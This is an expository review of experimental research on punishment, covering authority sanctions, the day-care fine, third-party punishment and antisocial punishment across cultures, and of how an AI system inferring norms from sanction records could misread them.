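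Radkani and Saxe cite some real-life evidence from an early-2000s study of music file sharing. When young adults learned of more severe sanctions, those who had never shared files judged sharing more unethical, while those who had shared files judged it less unethical. Severe punishment of academic cheating likewise did not increase disapproval among students who had little trust in their institution. Learning of severe sanctions improved the file sharers' opinion of the act, but punishment never had this effect in the invented societies. Radkani and colleagues think this reversal occurs only when observers already believe that the authority gains by suppressing something right.

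### Why more punishments may not settle the matter

Authorities often hope that people will come to agree about a norm if they see enough punishments. Radkani and colleagues tested this in a fourth study. Participants saw Paji harshly punish four people for daxing on four consecutive days. One group of 57 believed at the start that daxing was wrong. A second group of 52 did not know whether it was wrong but believed that Paji was just. By the end, both groups thought that daxing was wrong and Paji was just.

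A third group of 56 started out believing that daxing was harmless. After the same four punishments, this group's view of daxing was still 2 points away from the first group's. The two groups had known nothing about Paji at the start, but they now also disagreed by about 1.7 points over how much Paji cared about justice.

People differ in their beliefs about authorities and acts before they see a punishment. In Radkani and colleagues' study 1, participants who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism, a scale that measures deference to authority and the desire to punish people who break norms, initially thought the authorities were more just and the acts more wrong than low scorers did. When the researchers simulated four further harsh punishments of a somewhat wrong act, the gap between high and low scorers stayed the same or grew.

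An AI system reading a sanction record also needs starting beliefs, and a simplified example shows how much can depend on them. Suppose that a forum moderator bans a newcomer for posting links to his own writing. The system thinks it equally likely that the forum considers this wrong and that it considers it harmless. It also gives a probability of 0.5 to the moderator being biased against newcomers. A just moderator bans people for wrong acts 80% of the time and for harmless ones 10% of the time, while a biased moderator bans newcomers 80% of the time whatever they did. This leaves four possibilities:

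| Possibility | Chance that a newcomer gets banned | Probability before any ban | After one ban | After very many bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong act, just moderator | 80% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1/3 |
| Wrong act, biased moderator | 80% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1/3 |
| Harmless act, just moderator | 10% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Harmless act, biased moderator | 80% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1/3 |

The first ban raises the probability that the act is wrong from 0.5 to 0.64, the sum of the first two rows. It raises the probability that the moderator is biased by the same amount. If the same moderator goes on to ban other newcomers for the same thing, the probability of wrongness after n bans is

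2 / (3 + (1/8)ⁿ)

The probability that the act is wrong is 0.663 after two bans and 0.666 after three, and it can never exceed two thirds. The bans soon rule out the combination of a just moderator and a harmless act, but they are equally likely under the other three possibilities, and the act is wrong in two of those. Adding the newcomers whom the moderator let off would not help, because the moderator lets off 20% of them under all three possibilities.

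The ceiling is 1/(1 + b), where b is the probability the system initially gave to the moderator being biased. It is 0.91 when b is 0.1 and 0.53 when b is 0.9. A longer log cannot make up for a poor estimate of b, whether the reader is a person or an artificial agent that infers norms by Bayes' rule. The estimate has to come from other evidence, such as researchers' measurements of bias in some police forces.

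One source of such evidence is how the moderator treats regulars who post links to their own work. Suppose a just moderator treats everyone alike, and a biased one bans regulars only 10% of the time, whatever they did. If the moderator bans a regular as well as the first newcomer, the probability that the act is wrong rises to 0.89. If the moderator lets the regular off, it falls to 0.52. If the log goes on to show that the moderator bans most newcomers and hardly any regulars, the system can be nearly certain of the bias, and the probability of wrongness returns to 0.5. The whole log then provides no evidence about whether such links violate the forum's norms. To detect the bias, the system needs a record of the regulars' posts that the moderator let pass, because a log of bans alone would look the same if regulars never posted such links.

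Bans by other moderators also raise the probability, provided that whether one moderator is biased is independent of whether the others are. If a second moderator bans a newcomer for the same thing, the probability rises to 0.76. It reaches 0.85 with a third moderator and 0.95 with a fifth, and approaches 1 as more are added. But if the moderators share their prejudices, a ban by the second adds no more evidence than another ban by the first, and the probability stays at 0.66. Moderators may also enforce a rule only because the others do, like the sceptics in Centola and colleagues' model, and then each further ban adds little evidence.

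### Message or incentive

So far, the severity of a punishment has served as a rough measure of how wrong the punisher thinks the act is. That measure is less reliable if people punish mainly to send a message. Many theories treat punishment as an incentive, which attaches an unpleasant consequence to an act so that people do it less. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) argues that people treat punishment as a signal whose meaning they have to work out.

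In the first of the four experiments, participants expected a harmless but communicative punishment to work as well as a harmful one. In the second, they preferred the harmless kind in some situations. The other two showed that people readily look for the message in a punishment and expect offenders to learn more when the message is easy to work out. The experiments mostly measured expectations, so they do not show that harmless punishments change behaviour as well as harmful ones do.

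An AI system that treated every penalty as a negative reward and ranked offences by the size of the penalty could get their order wrong. A club that makes a member apologise publicly may disapprove of his act far more than a club that fines him fifty pounds, even if he would rather apologise than pay.

Observers also take punishment as a sign that an act was harmful. *Crime Because Punishment* reports four experiments with 890 participants in which this signal influenced moral judgements. This makes it harder to check a sanction record against people's opinions, since they may condemn an act partly because they have seen others punished for it.

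*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* reports a study of how people learn from someone else's punishments, using the Ultimatum Game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. Rejecting it leaves both with nothing, so the second player can punish an unfair proposer by giving up their own share. People often reject splits that give them too little but rarely reject splits that give them too much. In the first experiment, 200 participants made decisions on behalf of a "teacher" and learned after each one whether the teacher would have accepted the split. For half of them, the teacher tended to reject unfair splits in either direction. When they later played for themselves, these participants became more willing than the others to reject splits that were unfairly generous to them.

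A model in which participants worked out how much the teacher disliked each kind of inequality fitted their choices better than one in which they only learned which response to give to each split. So they seem to have treated each rejection as evidence of what the teacher cared about. But the journal eLife rated the evidence incomplete, because the difference between the groups might come from guilt wearing off rather than from learning about equality.

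If punishments are messages, punishers can also choose them with an audience in mind. *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* models people who consider how observers will judge their motives before they decide whether to punish. *A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* distinguishes an authority that wants to change its audience's moral beliefs from one that wants the audience to think well of it, and simulates both in front of a polarised public. Nobody has yet tested the simulations' predictions on real authorities. But strategic punishment would weaken the test with the forum's regulars, because a biased moderator who knew that outsiders were reading the log could ban a regular now and then to look impartial.

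### Prohibition or price

A penalty can also leave it unclear whether the act is forbidden. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. The parents' contract specified no consequence for lateness. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who came more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Twelve weeks later the centres cancelled the fine.

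Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week each. They averaged 16 while it was in force and 19 in the four weeks after it ended. The four centres that never had a fine started with an average of 10 and ended with 8.

Suppose an AI system had only the centres' record of fines. The record would be empty for the first four weeks, when most parents were restraining themselves without any fine, and would then show a long list of penalties. The system might infer that the centres had begun to take lateness seriously, although the parents may have concluded from the fine that the centres did not consider lateness serious.

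Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. In one, parents did not know at first what would happen if they were late too often, and a strict owner might even expel the child. They inferred from the fine that the owner was mild and that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear, and they went on believing this after the fine ended. Radkani and colleagues describe this kind of inference, but here it rested on a mistake, because the fine was the researchers' idea and not the owners'. An AI system could make the same mistake about a moderator who was only carrying out head office policy.

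The other explanation is that the fine changed the norm. A teacher who stayed late for free was being generous, and parents felt they should not take advantage of her. Once lateness had a price, they could buy as much of it as they liked. Gneezy and Rustichini add a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity", to explain why parents kept coming late after the fine ended. They admit that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal, and they cannot rule out either explanation. Under the first explanation, lateness was still wrong and parents had only stopped worrying about the consequences. The list of payments would be the same under the second, even though lateness was no longer wrong and the "fine" was not really a sanction.

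Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, drawing on Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), explains the standard way to tell a sanction from a price. A sanction makes a person's costs jump at the point where forbidden conduct begins, while a price does not. By this test the day-care fine was a sanction, since it went from nothing to 10 shekels after ten minutes. If parents treated it as a price anyway, an AI system cannot rely on the form of a penalty to show how people understand it.

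The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein (2005), in *Discussion of 'BEHAVIORAL ECONOMICS'*, found it hard to believe that the experiment had gone as described. In passages quoted by Econlib, he complains that nobody checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he could not get permission to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment at ten centres, recorded each family's lateness, and made arrangements so that Rubinstein could call the managers. Lateness again rose at the six centres with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. It increased most among the families who had been late most often at the start. This answers part of the criticism, but the same researchers ran both studies and used the same small fine.

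Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, tested whether people treat a fine as a price. They paid participants in advance to do a task. Anyone who then failed to do it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some contracts had no penalty for this, while others required a small or a proportionate payment to the partner. On average, the penalties made no difference, but people who generally cared about others did less of the work when there was a penalty, and more selfish people did more.

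In another version, the payment went to the experimenter instead of the partner, and the people who cared about others became more likely to do the work. Kornhauser and colleagues conclude that paying the partner had felt like buying a way out of the contract, while paying an outsider felt like a penalty. If that is right, fines that go to the injured party, as they did in medieval Iceland, may be especially hard to interpret. Knowing who received the money would help an AI system somewhat to tell a price from a penalty.

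An observer may learn less from what the payment is called. *Fee vs Fine* describes an experiment in which a monetary penalty led some participants to stop taking money and others to start. More participants stopped when the penalty was called a "fee" than when it was called a "fine", although a fee sounds more like a price. The penalty also changed what participants thought the norm was, but this did not explain why the two words had different effects.

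## Laboratory experiments on bystanders who punish

Third-party punishment looks like better evidence of a norm than a victim's retaliation, because a bystander has no injury to avenge. For this reason, the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, who published the standard experiment on third-party punishment in 2004, recommended using it to find out a group's norms. They also thought rewards from bystanders were better evidence than rewards from beneficiaries, since people who benefit from someone's good conduct may reward it out of gratitude alone.

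*What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (2012) gives some reason to be wary of treating victims' punishments as evidence of norms. In its two studies of a trust game, one player entrusted money to another, who could repay the trust or cheat. Participants learned how willing their partner was to cheat other people, and they trusted habitual cheats less. But when a partner cheated them, the partner's history did not affect whether they punished. They punished 47% of cheating partners in one study and 64% in the other. If they had been defending a norm, they should have punished habitual cheats more often.

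People who hear about a punishment seem to draw this distinction too. Chen, Zeng and Ma (2020), in *The source of punishment matters*, told 122 Chinese students about a player who had given away only 20 of 100 points and had then received a message calling him selfish. Half the students believed the message came from the recipient, and half believed it came from an uninvolved third party. Students in the third-party group guessed that other students would give 29 points on average and would approve of giving 32, while the other group guessed 26 and 28. The third-party group also gave more when their own turn came. Both groups read the same message, so the difference came from who they thought had sent it. The experiment does not show that the students were right to trust the third party more.

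### The dictator game with an observer

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to another, who has no say. Fehr and Fischbacher added an observer to this game. The dictator had 100 points, worth 30 Swiss francs, and could give away up to 50 of them in steps of ten. The observer had 50 points and could spend them on "deduction points", each of which took three points from the dictator. The instructions never used the word "punish". The players were students in Zurich who stayed anonymous and played only once, so observers could not expect to earn anything by punishing.

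Before observers knew what the dictator had given, they said how many points they would deduct for each possible gift, and the answer that matched the real gift took effect. Economists call this the strategy method. It produces data even on gifts that dictators rarely make, although people may feel less angry about an offence they are only imagining.

About 60% of the 22 observers punished dictators at each level of giving below an equal split. When the dictator gave nothing, observers spent 14 points on average, which reduced the dictator's total by 42. The penalty shrank steadily as the gift grew and was close to zero at 50 points. Dictators lost about 8.4 points for every 10 they held back, so they still gained slightly by giving less.

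An AI system could have worked out from these decisions alone that the norm was an equal split. But the data were far more complete than an ordinary sanction record, because they covered every possible offence and included each decision not to punish.

In another experiment, 24 observers watched a prisoner's dilemma in which each of two players could either keep 10 points or give them up so that the other player received 30. When only one player kept the points, 46% of observers punished that player. When both did, only 21% punished, and the average penalty per player fell from 3.4 points to 0.6. The observers seem to have applied a norm that people should cooperate with those who cooperate. A record that listed only each act and its penalty would make that norm look weak or erratic, because the same act would appear with a penalty in some cases and without one in others.

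In the prisoner's dilemma, a fifth of observers punished players when both had kept their points, even though those players ended up with 25 each and the observer had 40. The motive can't have been that the players were richer than the observer, which might have been the only reason observers punished selfish dictators in the dictator game.

Fehr and Fischbacher then compared bystanders with victims. For every 10 points that a dictator fell short of an equal split, recipients deducted about 4.5 points if he was their own dictator and 2.1 if he belonged to another group. A dictator who could be punished by the victim earned most by giving half, while one who could be punished only by a bystander earned most by giving 10 points. Bystanders' punishments may be clearer evidence of a norm, but they are weaker and less frequent.

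### The same game in other societies

Students in Zurich are not typical of people in general. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, ran a simplified version of the game and two other games with 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents, including foragers, herders, farmers and city workers. The stake was a day's local wage. The third party received half that amount and could give up a fifth of it to reduce the first player's money by 30% of the stake. With a stake of $100, punishment would leave a player who kept $90 with $60, and the punisher with $40 instead of $50.

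In every population, people punished more often as the split became less equal. Overall, two-thirds of third parties punished a player who gave nothing, but only about 28% did so among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania, compared with over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. Differences between populations accounted for 38% of the variation in how people punished. When Henrich and colleagues left the populations out of the analysis, age, sex, education, household size, income and wealth together explained only 11%.

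An AI system would therefore have to interpret a bystander's silence differently in different places. Suppose three bystanders independently let an act pass. If 90% of people punish breaches of a norm, all three would let a breach pass only once in a thousand times, so the act was probably acceptable. If 28% do, all three would let 37% of breaches pass, so their silence is only weak evidence that the act was acceptable.

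Populations that punished more also gave more in a dictator game where nobody could punish, which suggests some connection between punishment and how people behave when they are not under threat. But the connection is loose. In Henrich and Henrich's *Fairness Without Punishment*, villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji were much less willing to punish than American students, and most accepted offers of nothing in the Ultimatum Game. Their interpretation, as the title indicates, is that a community can have fairness without much punishment to sustain it.

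More recent comparisons do not produce a simple ranking of cultures either. Ye and Wang (2025), in *Cultural Individualism–Collectivism and Third‐Party Punishment and Compensation*, gave 104 Chinese and 100 American adults descriptions of four crimes, including a robbery and a poisoning. Participants said how much of a hypothetical day's income they would donate towards a lawyer to get the offender punished, and how much towards one to get the victim compensated. The Chinese participants offered more for both purposes, and their stronger belief in putting the group before the individual statistically accounted for part of the difference. Kamei, Sharma and Walker found less third-party punishment in India than in the United Kingdom, although people usually consider India more collectivist. These results may not conflict, because one study used hypothetical donations and the other a cooperation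 game. But they suggest that a single measure of "collectivism" is a poor basis for interpreting a community's punishments.

Kamei and colleagues also let bystanders punish one another. In the United Kingdom, bystanders heavily punished peers who failed to punish a defector, much as Boyd and Richerson's moralists would have done. This gives bystanders a self-interested reason to punish defectors.

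### Punishing to look trustworthy

Even without such pressure, a bystander may gain a good reputation by punishing. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) models how this could make up for what the punisher loses. One player, the signaller, has a chance to punish a selfish stranger. Another, the chooser, then decides whether to take the signaller as a partner. Some signallers are trustworthy and others exploitative, but the chooser cannot tell which is which. The loss from punishing can be small or large, and it is small more often for trustworthy signallers, who may, for example, have more partners to protect them from retaliation. Signallers punish only when the loss is small.

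On average, the chooser gains by accepting a signaller who punishes if

P(cheap | trustworthy) / P(cheap | exploitative) > c/b

Here b is the probability that a signaller is trustworthy times the chooser's gain from such a partner, and c is the probability that a signaller is exploitative times the chooser's loss.

Suppose that half of all signallers are trustworthy, and that a chooser gains 1 from a trustworthy partner and loses 2 from an exploitative one. Then b is 0.5, c is 1, and the ratio on the left must be more than 2. If punishing requires little sacrifice 40% of the time for trustworthy signallers and 10% of the time for exploitative ones, the ratio is 4. Four out of five punishers are then trustworthy, and accepting one brings an average gain of 0.4, whereas accepting someone at random brings an average loss of 0.5. Choosers therefore accept only signallers who punish, and signallers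 punish in order to be accepted, even if none of them care about the norm. But if some other act, such as helping, gives choosers much better information, they ignore punishment and signallers stop punishing.

Jordan and colleagues tested this online with about 1,200 pairs of participants, each made up of a signaller and a chooser. Some signallers could punish a stranger who had refused to share, some could share money themselves, and some could do both. The chooser then decided how much money to entrust to the signaller, who decided how much to return.

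When punishing was the only possible signal, 41% of signallers punished. Choosers entrusted punishers with 16 percentage points more of their money than non-punishers, and punishers returned 8 points more. When signallers could also share, 30% punished. Choosers then entrusted punishers with only 4 points more, and punishers returned no more than non-punishers. Sharing was a strong signal whether or not punishment was possible.

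Despite these results, punishment is still evidence of a norm. A bystander who punishes selfishness to look good must believe that the audience disapproves of it, so the punishment shows what he thinks other people expect. It is much weaker evidence of what he cares about himself, and if he is wrong about his audience, as people are under pluralistic ignorance, the record will contain his mistake. The number of punishments is also a poor guide to the strength of a norm. It fell by about a quarter when people had another way to show their character, although nothing suggests that they minded selfishness less.

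Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, found that bystanders spent more on punishment when a future partner would hear about it. Their spending did not clearly rise further when they had to compete to be chosen. Each cent spent on punishing took only one cent from the selfish player. Bystanders spent an average of 9 cents out of 50, and 58% did not punish at all. Only about half answered every question about the rules correctly, so some may not have understood what they were paying for.

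### Do the experiments prompt people to punish?

A participant who receives money, watches a stranger behave selfishly and then sees a button for deducting points can easily guess that the experiment is about punishment, even if the instructions avoid the word. The participant also has little else to do. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, suspect that this lack of alternatives accounts for much of the punishment in laboratories. Outside the laboratory, people can refuse to help an offender later, avoid him or compensate his victim, and studies there often find them unwilling to punish.

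Pedersen, McAuliffe and McCullough (2018) tried to study punishment in experiments where it was not the obvious purpose. Participants were insulted or saw someone else insulted, and later had a chance to retaliate. Those who had been insulted got angry and retaliated, and those who had seen a friend insulted did so to a lesser degree. Those who had seen one stranger insult another were somewhat angry but generally did nothing. Third-party punishment is attractive as evidence of norms because the bystander is disinterested, but if these results are typical, disinterested bystanders rarely punish outside the games designed to look for such punishment.

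Defenders had already answered earlier criticisms that bystanders punish selfish dictators out of envy and that the strategy method inflates punishment. Jordan, McAuliffe and Rand (2015), in *The effects of endowment size and strategy method on third party punishment*, varied how much money the third party had and whether the experiment used the strategy method. Poorer third parties reported more envy, but neither change significantly affected punishment, which was associated with anger rather than envy. This is a good answer to both criticisms, but it doesn't address the later one, because participants still faced an explicit opportunity to punish.

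A better defence is that a prompt can explain why participants punish at all, but less easily what they punish. Nobody told the observers in Zurich to deduct more for smaller gifts, or less from a defector whose partner had also defected. In the 15-society study, people from very different cultures all punished unequal splits more than equal ones. Participants might have guessed that the researchers wanted this pattern, but they would have needed to know the norm to guess it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence about the content of norms than about how often bystanders enforce them. An AI system that estimated enforcement rates from these games would probably overestimate how often bystanders punish in real life, and so would too readily infer that an unpunished act was acceptable.

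### What the size of a penalty measures

In the dictator game, larger penalties went with larger departures from an equal split, but the size of a penalty is not always a good guide to wrongness. The psychologist Fiery Cushman (2008) found that people judged how wrong an act was mainly by what the person who did it had believed and intended. When they decided how much punishment that person deserved, they also gave weight to the harm that resulted.

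For example, two drivers look at their phones at the wheel, and one of them hits a cyclist. People may think both drivers were equally wrong and still want a much harsher penalty for the one who hit the cyclist. An AI system that treated penalties as a measure of wrongness would conclude that using a phone at the wheel is usually trivial and only occasionally serious. It would also underestimate how wrong it is to try to harm someone and fail.

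Intentions affect penalties as well. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) had 111 men in Zurich play 54 trust games, each with different people. In each game, the participant and another player could entrust money to a trustee, who might return half of it, a quarter or nothing. The participant could then pay to reduce the trustee's earnings. In some games the trustee chose what to return, and in others a computer chose for him. Participants punished trustees more for their own choices than for the computer's. When the victim was the other player, this difference appeared only if the trustee returned nothing.

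Crockett and colleagues also varied whether the trustee would find out that he had been punished. Under open punishment, a message told him whether the participant had punished him. Under hidden punishment, he lost the money but could not discover why his earnings were low, so the punishment could not teach him anything. Victims and bystanders both used hidden punishment, and used it more against trustees who had returned nothing, but they punished more often and more heavily when the trustee would know. The same offence could therefore receive different penalties, because people pay something to make an offender suffer and extra to tell him he did wrong.

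The participants' own explanations did not separate these motives well. On a five-point scale, they rated reasons connected with deterrence 3.1 on average and reasons connected with retribution only 1.8. Those who reported stronger deterrence motives punished more when the offender would know. There was no such match for retribution, so some people who spent money on hidden punishment did not describe themselves as wanting revenge. The reasons punishers give may therefore not be their actual reasons for punishing, which is a difficulty for the proposal by Edelman and colleagues to learn values from people's reasons as well as their choices.

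Some measures of punishment hardly respond to the seriousness of the offence. In Ye and Wang's study, half of the participants read about crimes with mild consequences and half about the same crimes with severe ones. The first group rated the harm at 5.1 out of 10 and the second at 8.4, but the amounts they offered towards punishing the offender did not differ significantly. Ye and Wang suggest that the desire for justice was strong enough in both groups to override the difference in harm. Another possible reason is that each participant saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with. Courts and moderators usually see a range of cases, which may make their penalties more consistent.

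In most laboratory games, a punisher loses less than the person punished, so every deduction improves the punisher's position relative to the target. Raihani and Bshary think that people often punish to catch up with competitors or get ahead of them. They point out that free riders in one experiment punished as much as cooperators did, which would be odd if punishment came from a commitment to cooperation. Some players also punish people who were generous. A large penalty may therefore reflect a serious offence, or only a low cost to the punisher.

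### When the offender is a friend

The players in most of these games are anonymous, whereas people in villages, offices and online forums often know whom they are punishing. Xiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment*, asked Chinese students to imagine that a player who divided 100 yuan unfairly was either a stranger or a close friend whose name they wrote down. Each student had 50 yuan to spend on punishment, and each yuan spent took two from the player. The students punished friends less than strangers.

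That leniency depended on the victim. Students punished a friend more if the victim was also the friend's friend than if the victim was a stranger. More generally, they punished more heavily when the offender had the same relationship with the victim as with them, whether that was friendship or no relationship at all. Xiang and colleagues explain this by how threatened the bystander feels. Someone who sees a friend cheat another friend may fear being next, but has less reason to worry if the friend cheats a stranger. In their data, the students' sense of threat accounted for the effect.

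The offending friends were imaginary and the participants were all students, so real friendships may work differently. But if the explanation is right, a bystander who hasn't been harmed may still punish to prevent future harm to himself. A forum moderator who bans strangers for insulting regulars but overlooks regulars' insults to newcomers could be protecting himself, without believing that newcomers deserve less courtesy. An AI system that did not know who was friends with whom might infer a different norm about insults for each group.

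### Compensation and reward

Bystanders can also respond to a wrong by helping the victim, and they often seem to prefer this to punishing. Batistoni and colleagues assigned some bystanders to a version of their game in which they could give money to the person the dictator had treated unfairly. These bystanders spent more on helping than the others spent on punishing.

Compensating a victim also wins more approval than punishing. When participants in *Why we don't always punish* chose partners for a trust game, 82% preferred a third party who had compensated the victim. They were more willing to choose someone who had punished as a bystander than as a victim. They also judged inaction more harshly in bystanders than in victims. Of those who had accepted an unfair offer made to themselves, 73% were still acceptable as partners, compared with 45% of those who had accepted one on another person's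 behalf. *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation* reports 24 studies with 21,296 participants, in which even people who would rather punish than compensate preferred partners who compensate.

A sanction record would leave out most of this, since compensation goes to the victim and need not impose anything on the offender. A community that responded to wrongs mainly by helping the victims could have strong norms and almost no recorded punishments. Adding compensation to the data would fill part of the gap, but it is less specific evidence of a breach, because a bystander who gives money away may simply be generous. According to *Third-Party Punishment or Compensation?*, people earn a good reputation by compensating even someone who was not a victim, whereas those who punish cooperators get a bad one.

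Much less evidence exists on whether bystanders reward good conduct as readily as they punish bad conduct. In the typical experiment, according to *Third Party Reward and Punishment* (Almenberg, Dreber and colleagues, 2010), the observer can only pay to reduce a player's earnings. Rewards from strangers should be free of gratitude, as Fehr and Fischbacher argued, but they have an ambiguity that punishments lack, because people also reward conduct that no norm requires. People praise a man who runs into a burning house to save a neighbour's child, but most of them would not blame him for waiting for the fire brigade. An AI system that read every reward as a sign of a norm would wrongly infer that everyone expected him to go in.

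## Experiments in which the blameless were punished

People sometimes punish those who do more than a norm requires. In several experiments, participants paid to punish the players who had given most to their group. Punishing someone who cooperated at least as much as the punisher did is called antisocial punishment. Courts sometimes convict innocent people because they get the facts wrong, but these punishers knew exactly what their targets had done.

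Suppose a new employee volunteers for weekend shifts and a colleague stops speaking to her. He may be enforcing an office norm against making others look lazy. An AI system that inferred this norm from his silence would be right, even if the norm is bad. But if he is taking revenge because she complained about his lateness, the system would learn a norm against volunteering that nobody in the office holds.

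### A round of the public goods game

Most of the evidence comes from the public goods game. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used a version in which four players each receive 20 tokens and decide at the same time how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, including players who put nothing in. A contributed token therefore earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, but only 20 if nobody contributes.

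Suppose Ann and Ben contribute 20 tokens each, Carl contributes 10 and Dora contributes nothing. The project holds 50 tokens and pays 20 to each player, so Ann and Ben have 20 tokens, Carl has 30 and Dora has 40. Each player then sees what everyone contributed and can assign up to ten deduction points to each of the others. A point takes three tokens from the target and one from the punisher. If Ann assigns five points to Dora, Ann falls to 15 tokens and Dora to 25, which is ordinary punishment of a free rider. If Dora instead assigns five points to Ann, Dora falls to 35 and Ann to 5, which is antisocial punishment.

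Whether punishment counts as antisocial depends only on how the target's contribution compares with the punisher's. If Carl had also contributed nothing, Dora's punishment of him would count as antisocial, although he would hardly be blameless. Figures for antisocial punishment therefore include the punishment of some people who would be at fault under almost any norm of cooperation.

### Sixteen cities

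Herrmann and colleagues ran this game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, always in the same group, and never learned who had punished them. Punishment of free riders differed only slightly between cities, but antisocial punishment, in which students punished people who had given as much as they had or more, differed a great deal. In some cities, students punished these people about as harshly as they punished free riders. The table ranks the cities by how much students spent on antisocial punishment, from most to least.

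| City | Average contribution without punishment (of 20 tokens) | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
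| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |

*Justine Effect* (Kuběna, Houdek and colleagues, 2014) puts the antisocial share of punishment in this study at 6% in Melbourne and 48% in Muscat. An AI system that assumed the target of every deduction had given less than the punisher would rarely be wrong in Melbourne but would be wrong almost half the time in Muscat.

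The players seem to have had a similar difficulty. In cities with little antisocial punishment, low contributors who were punished usually gave more in the next round. Where antisocial punishment was common, they hardly changed how much they gave, perhaps because giving more would not have protected them. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90 (−1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites). In five of the 16 cities, the chance to punish made no clear difference to how much people gave.

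Herrmann and colleagues compared these results with national measures of the strength of civic norms and the rule of law. The first was based on a survey that asked people how justified it is to evade tax, cheat on benefits or dodge fares. The second was an index that covers the courts, the police and the enforcement of contracts. Antisocial punishment was harsher where either was weaker, and each relationship held after controlling for the other. Students also punished free riders more where civic norms were stronger.

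An AI system might use such measures to decide how far to trust a sanction record from an unfamiliar country. But the correlations rest on only 16 groups of students, two of them Swiss, and antisocial punishment was also related to other national characteristics, such as individualism. A national average may also be a poor guide to any particular situation. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) compares two games played by students in Valencia, Spain, with instructions that differed by a single line. Antisocial punishment was common in the standard game but rare in the other, where the lowest contribution in the group determined what the project paid, so nobody could profit from other people's generosity by giving less. Punishment greatly increased contributions in that second game.

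### Revenge and rivalry

A free rider who has lost tokens to punishment may want to retaliate. Players could not see who had punished them, but the high contributors were the obvious suspects. Herrmann and colleagues found that, across all the cities, players did more antisocial punishment when they had lost more tokens to punishment in the previous round. The pattern was strong in seven individual cities, weak in two and statistically unclear in the other seven. If Dora takes tokens from Ann, a high contributor, an AI system that saw only that round might conclude that the group disapproves of generosity. The previous round might show that someone had just punished Dora.

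Revenge cannot be the only motive for punishment, because people also punish the blameless when they have nothing to avenge. *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment* (Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani, 2016) reports an online game with 2,400 people, mostly from the United States and India. Each pair played once. The second player could take 20 cents from the first or do nothing, and the first player could then pay 10 cents to reduce the second player's money by 30 cents. The researchers varied the starting amounts so that a theft left the thief poorer than the victim, equally rich or richer. For example, a victim who started with 70 cents had 50 after the theft, while a thief who started with 10 cents had 30 and one who started with 50 had 70.

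American players punished 11% of thieves who ended up no richer than their victims and 27% of those who ended up richer. They seldom punished partners who had taken nothing. Indian players punished 19% and 50% of these two groups of thieves, and punished partners who had taken nothing about as often as thieves who ended up no richer. Bone and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study that used the same game and found that 16% of Indian players and 3% of American players had punished a partner who took nothing.

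India scored lower on civic norms than any country in the 16-city study, so the result fits the earlier correlation. But only 176 of the potential punishers were in India, and they punished more in every condition, so they may have punished innocent partners because they were generally readier to punish. Bone and colleagues think some players were competing for status, since punishing raised a player's earnings relative to the partner's by 20 cents whether or not the partner was a thief.

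If rivalry is the motive, antisocial punishment should disappear when it no longer improves the punisher's relative position. Kuběna and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that varied how much a punished person lost for each unit the punisher spent. Free riders spent 46% of their punishment money on cooperators when each unit took 3.3 units from the cooperator, and none when it took only one. Cooperators punished free riders at almost the same rate in both cases. An AI system given data on what each punishment did to both parties could therefore discount the ones that put the punisher ahead.

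Kuběna and colleagues' own experiment is harder to explain by rivalry. They put 118 players into groups of 12 and reshuffled the groups after every round, which gave players little chance to take revenge. As usual, people who gave more generally received less punishment, but among the top quarter of contributors, those who gave more received more punishment. The highest contributors received an average of 0.31 penalty marks, compared with 0.16 for other players who gave more than the median. The highest contributors had kept the least money, so a player who wanted to get ahead of the others had little reason to punish them.

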